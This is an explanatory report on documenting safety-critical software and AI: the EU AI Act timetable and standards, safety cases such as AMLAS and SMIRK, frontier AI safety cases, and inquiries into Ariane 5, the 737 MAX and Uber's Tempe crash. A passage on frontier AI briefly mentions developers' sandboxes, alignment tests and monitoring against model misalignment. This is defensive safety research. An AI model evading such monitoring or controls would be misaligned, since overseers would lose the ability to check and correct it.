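No provider has to meet the seven duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 8 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the timetable as of 21 October.

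| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans that the Omnibus added |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as exam scoring |
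| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |

The Omnibus also simplified documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger firms. This grades paperwork by the size of the company, whereas DO-178C grades it by the severity of the possible accident. There are good economic reasons to spare small companies some paperwork, but their robots can injure people as badly as those from large companies.

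The delivery robot would probably count as machinery, and the Omnibus changed the rules for machinery too. The AI Act's duties apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, while the EU regulates AI in Section B products mainly through each industry's own law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B because applying both laws together might have led to overlaps. The robot's AI rules will therefore probably come mainly from machinery law, which has traditionally focused on injury.

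Companies that want to know what the duties mean in practice are waiting for harmonised standards. A provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, and the European Parliament's research service lists the missing standards among the reasons for delaying the high-risk duties.

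The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026. Its draft, *prEN 18286*, has an annex on how it corresponds to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard used across industries. The draft also includes a good deal of safety work, with clauses on monitoring a product after sale and reporting serious incidents, and an annex on estimating risk to the people affected. A company that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but would still have to show by other means that it had managed its risks and governed its data.

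The people who write harmonised standards have considerable power because they decide in detail what a short legal phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" requires. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 for more openness about how standards organisations develop the AI standards.

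### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate set of duties, and the Commission points them to a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The transparency chapter applies broadly to providers of general-purpose models. Signatories fill in a standard form about the model's design, its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. They keep the form up to date and share information from it with regulators and companies that build products on the model. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers have to identify such risks, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, and report serious incidents.

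Under this code, a developer must provide basic documentation whether or not anyone has found a hazard, probably because downstream companies need the information to do their own safety work. Aviation, by contrast, requires no traceability for software at Level E.

The one overlap between the two chapters is documentation. The safety and security chapter also commits providers to keeping records of how they assessed and reduced systemic risk, and to publishing summaries where needed. The code therefore places records of training data under transparency and records of risk assessments under safety.

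According to European Parliament Research, the Commission presents the code as a tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only harmonised standards bring a legal presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### What a classification can establish

Classifications are good evidence of who is responsible for what. Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible for the robot's design and technical file. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If logs from a collision are missing, an authority can use these duties to identify who should have kept them.

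The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment under which providers must assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. Those who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without such an assignment, the team that trained a model and the safety team might each assume that the other had looked for hazards. The report compares the commitment's measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist.

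It is much harder to learn from a classification whether a practice reduces harm. A named risk owner may do the job badly, and a provider can complete every document Article 11 requires even if its hazard analysis missed the kerb ramps. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes critics who argue that the Act relies on procedural conformity where it should demand substantive, continuing assessment. The critics may be wrong, since Article 9 requires providers to keep revising their risk management throughout a system's life. Nobody can check either view against accident figures before the high-risk duties apply.

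Legal categories are only loosely connected to physical danger, as the move of machinery from one section of Annex I to the other shows. The move changed the rules for a delivery robot's detector on 27 July 2026 without changing the robot's likelihood of hitting someone.

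## How safety cases use records as evidence

Engineers can also use much of the material in the technical file required by the AI Act as evidence in a safety case, which is an argument that a system is acceptably safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan date the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. British law has required safety cases for offshore installations since the 1990s, and the UL 4600 standard requires one for driverless vehicles.

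### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case divides a top claim about the system into sub-claims that are easier to check, explains why the sub-claims together make the top claim true, and gives evidence for each sub-claim. It also states the context, meaning the conditions under which the top claim is made.

In a safety case for the delivery robot's brakes, for example, the top claim is that they stop the robot within one metre. The context is a robot carrying up to 20 kilograms at no more than five kilometres an hour, on slopes no steeper than one in twelve. One sub-claim is that new brakes achieve this, and the evidence is a test report from the steepest permitted slope, in the wet, with a full load. Another is that the pads never wear thin enough to matter, and the evidence is the workshop's inspection records. The argument is that speed, load, slope, grip and wear determine the stopping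 distance, and that the tests and inspections cover the worst case of each. If the company starts delivering on slopes steeper than one in twelve, the test report no longer supports the claim, even though it is still accurate.

Safety cases often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case framework that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. A reader can see the test results but has to guess why they would rule out the risk. The system may be unable to carry out such an attack, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to make it do so.

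Many engineers draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims in boxes and lines connecting them to the evidence below. An evidence node holds only a reference to a document, such as a test report. The document can stay in the team's ordinary files, where other engineers use it to find bugs.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building a safety case around a learned component. At the end of each of its six stages, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern with its own claims and records.

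| Stage | What the team has to argue | Records it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's designers gave it | Descriptions of the system, the component and the surroundings |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's detailed requirements preserve the intent of the system's | Results of expert reviews or simulations |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to train and test a model that meets those requirements | Data requirements, a log of how people collected and processed the data, and the results of checks on it |
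| 4. Learning | The team chose and trained the model sensibly | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw | Independent test results and a log of how testers kept the data secret |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model is part of the system | Integration tests and a log of expected errors |

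The supermarket that forecasts its lettuce orders might well have a development log, internal test results and a record of how it cleaned its data. AMLAS calls for these records because they help to support claims about safety requirements, but the supermarket has no safety requirements.

The requirements begin in everyday language. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. "Correct position" is too vague to test, so the team defines it measurably, such as within five pixels of the true position. It also adds a robustness requirement that the model find people whatever their pose. General accuracy can't replace these measures well, because some errors are more dangerous than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 could kill somebody, whereas reading it as 30 would only hold up the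 traffic behind.

In AMLAS, testers rather than developers collect the verification data. They look for realistic ways to make the model fail, including combinations that ordinary data collection would rarely capture, such as fog, ice and an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road. They hide these data from the developers, who might otherwise fix only those examples and not the general weakness. When a test reveals a weakness, the team returns to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more pictures in bright sunlight.

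The entire argument assumes that the system's designers correctly defined the safety requirements they passed down. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption openly and leave its justification to the safety case for the whole system. A team could therefore complete all six stages correctly for the robot's detector, and its case would still depend on someone else's hazard analysis.

### A braking system in a simulator

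Companies seldom publish complete safety cases, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. It covers SMIRK, an emergency braking system that they built with Swedish companies over two years and that runs only in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a learned detector then uses the camera image to classify each object as a pedestrian or not.

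The team settled on two hazards in a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily kill someone, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

The operational design domain, the stated conditions in which SMIRK has to work, is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour. Even so, the safety case contains 34 documents and other items. One table links the requirements for the data to the safety requirements they serve. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements and added two missing ones, on detecting pedestrians of any size and appearance.

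The team added a "safety cage" to guard against ghost braking. Its main part is a second network that compresses each image of an object and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs familiar things well, so a poor copy suggests something unlike the training data, and SMIRK then does not brake for it. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model tested the detector with and without this network.

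| Measure | Limit in the results | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correctly marked pedestrian, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

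The detector alone made too many false detections. Adding the cage fixed this, but the system then missed about fourteen times as many pedestrians within 80 metres. This trade-off makes more sense given the hazards than on accuracy alone, because a driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. They published enough for a reader to check this, and the last row of the table is doubtful. The written requirement allows repeated misses in only 1 per cent of runs, but they apply a limit of 3 per cent in the results. SMIRK had repeated misses in 2.3 per cent of runs, so it passes only under the looser limit.

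The average also obscures differences between the three simulated people in the verification images: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. All the extra misses caused by the cage were within 50 metres, and 92 per cent were of the construction worker. Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, so the cage probably classified him as an anomaly. If he appears at that range about as often as the child does, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8 per cent of images, which is over the 7 per cent limit. In the simulated drives, though, the car braked for him every time.

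Those drives included 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second. The car had hardly slowed when it hit her. This test counts as a pass because the requirement is that SMIRK start braking when a collision is imminent. No brakes could have stopped the car in time, but a reader who saw only "all tests passed" might think nobody was hit.

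Some of the limits have little to do with the hazards. The 93 per cent figure comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues found by experiment that SMIRK's detector can reach it, but that result doesn't establish that the remaining misses are tolerable.

The legal discussions were also difficult. The companies were so reluctant to appear liable for anything that the project largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what. A safety case normally needs those records so that a reviewer can ask the right person about a mistake.

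### One test report for the delivery robot

The robot's detector has a test report too: it found 970 of the 1,000 people in the test set. To use this as safety evidence, the team needs a claim that starts from a hazard. H-1, from the hazard analysis, is that the robot is too close to a person to stop in time. A fragment of the case might read:

- Context: the robot drives at up to five kilometres an hour on mapped pavements, in daylight, in wet or dry weather
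- Claim 1: the robot does not get too close to a person on its path to stop in time [H-1]
- Claim 1.1: the detector marks anyone on the path before the robot is within three metres
- Claim 1.2: the planner commands a stop whenever the detector marks someone within three metres
- Claim 1.3: the brakes then stop the robot within one metre
- Claim 1.4: the robot stops delivering when the light falls below the level that counts as daylight

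The argument is that, for someone already on the path ahead, H-1 can arise only if the detector misses the person, the planner does not respond to the mark, the brakes are too weak, or the robot is operating outside its stated conditions. Each sub-claim addresses one of these causes. The planner's labels and tests support claim 1.2, and the brake case supports claim 1.3.

The detector's report belongs under claim 1.1, but its results are for people in single pictures, while the claim is about a whole approach. At top speed the robot takes about five seconds to go from ten metres away from a person to three, and a camera taking ten pictures a second gives the detector some 50 chances to spot them. A man in a dark coat is just as hard to see in the next picture, so the detector could miss him in all 50, which would almost never happen if its misses were random. The team therefore needs tests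 on whole approaches, much as SMIRK's engineers counted misses in runs of five images.

The report's value depends on the claim beneath which the team files it.

| Claim | What the test report contributes |
|---|---|
| The detector found 97 per cent of the people in the test set | Full support, but the claim mentions no hazard |
| In daylight, the robot does not get too close to people on its path | Some support, if the test images resemble the route and the team also tests whole approaches |
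| At dusk, the robot does not get too close to people on its path | None, because no image shows dusk |
| The robot does not block anyone's way out of the road | None, because the robot blocks a kerb ramp when the detector is working |

Specifying "daylight" in the context of a safety case would have helped the company whose robot hit a man at half past four in November. The company delivered until six, so whoever wrote the case would have had to choose between stopping deliveries at sunset and gathering evidence about how the robot performed at dusk. Hawkins and colleagues use almost the same example. A pedestrian detector in a self-driving car relies on daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to a human driver when it gets too dark.

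Handing control to the operator works less well for the robot, because the operator sees the street through the same camera as the detector. The robot would do better to pull over somewhere harmless and wait for a person to collect it. The team then needs evidence that the robot does this reliably, which no test of the detector can provide.

### Frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have started using safety cases more recently. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with any future regulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

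Feakins and colleagues, one of whom also worked on AMLAS, object that safety cases for AI have lost much of what made the original kind useful. In many proposals, a developer finishes a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found none. Aircraft engineers also test their engines before release, but they base their case on design decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. AI developers choose the training data and methods, and a case could explain how those choices reduced a hazard. Tests arguably still have to provide more of the evidence than they do for aircraft, because nobody designs the inside of a large model the way engineers design an engine.

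Feakins and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep hazard logs, and think the companies are well placed to do so because they already test for dangerous behaviour and publish system cards. This slightly overstates how well placed they are, because a system card can report many tests without naming anyone responsible for acting on them, and it may omit hazards that nobody has tested for.

Their example of such reasoning concerns a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model gets this ability partly from its training text, which is too large for developers to remove every relevant passage. They therefore train the model on human feedback about its answers. Because this training is imperfect, they also teach the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" has to accept it or pay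 for further work. Someone reading the log can see why each measure is there and who accepted the remaining risk.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder. In older industries, engineers work out detailed safety requirements from the obligations set by regulations and standards. Feakins and colleagues call these derived safety requirements, and consider the difficulty of setting them among the biggest obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI. For example, no established standard specifies how often a model may give useful advice to someone culturing a pathogen.

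They also point out that if a model has any chance of causing human extinction, the severity of that harm seems infinite, and so does the risk. They suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop once the cost of further measures would be grossly out of proportion to their benefit. The principle works well for chemical plants, but it doesn't fully solve the problem here, because no cost seems out of proportion when the harm is infinite.

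OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes making the safety argument earlier than release: developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for each stage, including sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Records from all these stages could support a safety case that covers the model's whole life, as Feakins and colleagues want.

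A safety case that depends on a model's limited abilities may not hold for its successor. An assessor might find the evidence about the robot's detector poor but still agree that the robot is unlikely to kill anyone, because it weighs little and moves at walking pace. She would have much less reason to agree if the company built a heavier, faster robot with the same detector.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

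In the lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson objects to certifying a system based on an argument that it is safe, because someone can always construct such an argument, even for an unsafe system. Confirmation bias also leads people to look for evidence that supports their goal and to interpret what they find in its favour. An engineer asked to show that the robot is safe will notice the 970 people the detector found, while one asked to find out how it could hurt someone will start with the 30 it missed.

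The standard example is the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the engineers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They left many of the hazards open or unclassified. He found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

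Leveson writes that the investigators mainly blamed the use of safety cases. That goes further than Haddon-Cave, who blamed how this one was produced and wanted future cases to be shorter, clearer and more closely tied to real risks. He also suggested renaming them "risk cases", to remind writers to look for risks. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

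Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a related worry that writing safety cases for frontier AI distorts people's thinking, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development. They accept that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

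To counter confirmation bias more directly, defenders of safety cases say the authors should record doubts about their argument and then test them. Some engineers call such a doubt a "defeater", because it would defeat the claim if true. For instance, a reviewer might write beside claim 1.4 that the robot's light sensor could be facing a bright shop window while the pavement ahead is dark. The team would then drive the robot past lit shops at dusk, and either record that it stopped or move the sensor. If nobody has run the test, the doubt stays open and anyone reading the case can see it.

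AMLAS already includes part of this by requiring authors to state their assumptions and uncertainties and having independent testers try to break the model. Independence matters because people are bad at doubting their own work. An engineer who must list five doubts can easily choose five that she knows how to answer. The Nimrod's engineers also recorded hazards they had not resolved, and the aircraft kept flying. Recording a doubt protects people only if someone has the authority to stop the system until the team resolves it.

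This answer improves how people write safety cases, but it doesn't address Leveson's other complaint, that there is "almost no evidence" they are effective. SMIRK can't provide that evidence because it has never been on a road. The Nimrod inquiry showed how much a careless case can miss, but we can't infer from one accident how many others careful cases have prevented.

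## What accident investigations show about records and hazards

Accident reports such as the Nimrod inquiry's can show how a particular loss came about, including which document someone failed to write, read or question. Developers can then check whether the same thing could happen in their own project. These reports can't show how many losses good records have prevented.

Three official inquiries give enough detail to compare what developers had recorded before an accident with what investigators found afterwards. For each, we can ask whether the software did what its specification required, which hazard its developers missed, and whether better records would have prevented the harm or only helped explain it. Only the third case, in which a test car killed a pedestrian, involves perception software like the robot's detector.

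### Ariane 5 and the buried assumption

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off on its first flight and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The rocket had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Engineers prepared Ariane 5 for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but they kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

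Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board explains that the alignment function calculated a number related to that speed, and the software tried to convert it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, so the standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

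The shutdown complied with the specification, which required the supplier to stop the processor after any such error. That requirement was written with random hardware faults in mind, and switching to a second unit is a sensible remedy for those. But the second unit ran the same software on the same flight, so it didn't help, just as a second copy of the robot's detector wouldn't.

The engineers had considered this type of error and found seven variables that might cause it. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload limit of 80 per cent, and because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against a trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested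 the unit against it. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

This happened on a project with good records. In its foreword, the board praises the programme for the "completeness and traceability of documents". Yet the source code did not mention the reason for leaving three variables unprotected, and there were so many documents that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". Complete records help people who know what to look for, and no outside reviewer had a reason to look for this. Searching for orphans (code without a requirement) would probably not have helped either, because the alignment function did have a requirement, although it was for a different rocket.

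The board argues that every critical device should come with a statement of its operating limits, and that such a statement would have shown that the unit did not suit Ariane 5's trajectory. This is plausible, but the statement could have saved the rocket only if someone had compared the limits with the trajectory. The board seems to have recognised this, since it also recommended that outsiders join reviews and that reviewers consider the substance of an argument instead of checking that a verification had taken place. It wanted documents that justify design decisions to receive as much attention as the code.

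Records were very useful after the crash. Searchers found both units in the mangrove swamp around the launch site, and engineers read the error from the units' memories. A simulation using the real flight data reproduced the whole sequence of events. The board delivered its report 36 days after starting work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the scattered description

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed the following March. Both crashes involved MCAS, a software function that automatically pushes the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but it could not compare readings from several sensors and reject a wrong one.

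The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), asked a panel of experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities to review how it had certified the aircraft. The panel, known as the JATR, did not investigate the crashes. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) criticises the design, the assumptions behind it and the review process, not the coding. MCAS appears to have done what its designers intended when a sensor reported a high angle, but the sensor could be wrong.

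Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and relied on the pilots to deal with it. It assumed that they would recognise the problem within one second and react within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it by:

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

Pilots could easily correct that much. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, since the crew would undo each before the next. The JATR found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second reaction time. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected something to go wrong. Boeing's analysis also had not properly accounted for the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, which could distract the pilots from noticing the stabiliser.

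When Boeing analyzed how failures combine, it examined only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one gives no reading and the other gives a wrong one. It had already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Partly for this reason, it missed how dangerous a single wrong sensor had become.

The safety assessment also fell behind the design. Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and assessed its safety for that use, under revision C of the requirements. During flight tests, the company extended MCAS to low speeds in revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The JATR found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C, because Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case. A link between the assessment and the requirements could have flagged the assessment as out of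 date, as a safety build would after a change in the robot's speed, but it could not have shown that Boeing's judgement about high speed was wrong.

The JATR blamed fragmented descriptions, though not directly for the crashes. Many of the documents Boeing submitted were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but separate groups received the information in pieces. The JATR believes that if the technical staff had known the details, the FAA would probably have required a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The panel recommends that the FAA reject descriptions scattered in this way.

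This is the best evidence in the three cases that clearer documents could have prevented deaths, because it comes from specialists who spent two weeks examining the certification files. But it is still a judgement about what other people would have done, since someone at the FAA would have had to read the description, see the danger and insist on a change. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for five families of aircraft, while about 1,500 people worked in the part of Boeing that certified designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA also received the hazard assessments too late to influence the design, and combining them into one document would not have changed that. According to the JATR, they seemed to describe a design Boeing had already settled, when they should have helped to shape it.

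Some of Boeing's requirements had no trace links, and its engineers kept their assumptions on separate sheets outside the main requirements database, with no obvious way to check later whether they still held. The Ariane engineers had better traceability but also lost track of an assumption.

Pilots also lacked information about MCAS. Boeing's draft operating manual for crews described the function, but the final version left it out, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that Indonesian investigators included a lack of documentation about how systems would behave among the factors in the Lion Air crash. They also found that 31 pages were missing from the airline's October maintenance logs, and that the airline should have grounded the aircraft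 after faults on earlier flights. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that their final report lists nine contributing factors, so documentation alone does not explain the crash.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a car that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Several times a second, the system recorded what it detected, and the US National Transportation Safety Board used this data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

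| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Moving along the next lane and staying still, alternately | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still, then moving along the next lane | None |
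| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | One-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, and a plan to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but never predicted that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from the object's class and earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it ignored the earlier positions and started again. It therefore measured her steady progress across the road several times without using those measurements together. It was also not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

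The braking design made matters worse. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber was worried that false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the system therefore waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act, but it did not alert her that it was waiting. After that, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision while decelerating at no more than seven metres per second squared and increasing that deceleration by no more than five metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking therefore took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds. The emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car could not have stopped in time under these limits even without the pause. Braking hard could still have reduced the force of the impact, but the system was not designed to brake for that purpose.

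Volvo had equipped the car with emergency braking and collision warnings, but Uber switched these off while its own system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. It also found that Uber's system, which reported no faults during the trip, withheld emergency braking "in accordance with its design".

Uber knew that pedestrians might cross the road away from crossings. It trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. But Uber left this hazard to the operator, and in the autumn before the crash it reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. A hazard log that linked each hazard to the software's requirements would have had no requirement to list for these pedestrians, and a reviewer might have noticed that the only protection was a person watching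 the road. The change to one operator would then have been a good reason to revisit that entry. But Uber had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by her phone. A television programme had been streaming to her account throughout the trip. The agency judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed to the crash, and it attributed these failings to the company's weak safety culture. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

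Uber had a camera in each car that filmed the person in the driver's seat, and it might have used the video to identify unsafe operators before the accident. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company used this video to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But managers seldom looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the video of the operator involved in the accident. Uber needed someone to review the video it already had rather than record more.

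Those records helped Uber correct the design. Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes, allows for people crossing anywhere, and brakes without the one-second pause. When Uber replayed the crash in a simulation with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and did not hit her. This result shows that the changes address this accident, but it provides less evidence about the next one, because Uber made the changes after learning exactly how this woman had crossed.

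### Records before and after

| | Ariane 5 | Boeing 737 MAX | Uber test car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the software meet its specification? | Yes, when it shut down | Apparently | Yes, in its braking |
| What the developers relied on | A value staying small | Pilots reacting within four seconds | An operator watching the road |
| Records beforehand | Complete and traceable, but with the assumption buried | Scattered and partly out of date | Video that few people watched, and no formal safety plan |
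| What explained the loss or the oversight | Flight data and recovered memory | Certification files | Sensor data and video |
| Record most likely to have helped | A statement of the unit's limits | One full, current description of MCAS | A link from pedestrians away from crossings to a software requirement |

Machines automatically stored most of the records that explained the two crashes in the outer columns. A few written sentences might have prevented all three accidents, but a person had to think of writing them. Because data storage is cheap, a company can easily become very good at keeping automatic logs without getting better at writing down hazards. The robot's maker needed only an afternoon to explain the collision at dusk because its logs were excellent, but before the collision it had no written note about the light in November.

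Hindsight makes that missing sentence look more obvious than it was. The Ariane investigators knew which of three unprotected variables had overflowed, whereas a reviewer a year earlier would have had to consider all three, along with everything else in the project's files. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board remarks that reviews in a programme of that size resolve thousands of problems and potential failures. Some of those might have destroyed a rocket, and good documents may have helped reviewers find them. Nobody counted such cases, so we cannot compare them with the one failure.

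### Are requirements always to blame?

Leveson argues in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that almost all software-related accidents result from flawed requirements, not from coding errors or software design problems. In one of her examples, a test pilot in an F-16 commanded the landing gear to rise while the aircraft was on the runway, and the computer executed the command. The code worked, but nobody had required it to check for weight on the wheels.

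The 737 MAX fits Leveson's claim well. Ariane 5 fits it less well, because the board blamed "specification and design errors" and her wording excludes design. A programmer might also call the unprotected conversion a coding error. But the engineers left it unprotected on purpose, and they could have tested their reason for doing so if the requirements had included the right trajectory, so the case supports her claim more than it contradicts it.

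Uber's car is harder to classify. The requirements were flawed because they left out people who cross away from crossings, and the rule about emergency braking was arguably a flaw in them too. But the changing labels came from perception software that, like the robot's detector, learns its classes from examples, so a wrong label is neither a coding mistake nor a faulty instruction. Leveson drew the distinction for software that people write, and learned components need a third category for errors that come from training. A better requirement could still have made these errors less dangerous, for example by having the system remember where an object had been even when its label changed.

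The claim is also hard to refute because Leveson defines flawed requirements broadly. She includes cases in which software does something unsafe beyond what its requirements specify, which could describe many ordinary bugs. Three famous accidents also cannot establish what happens in almost all accidents.

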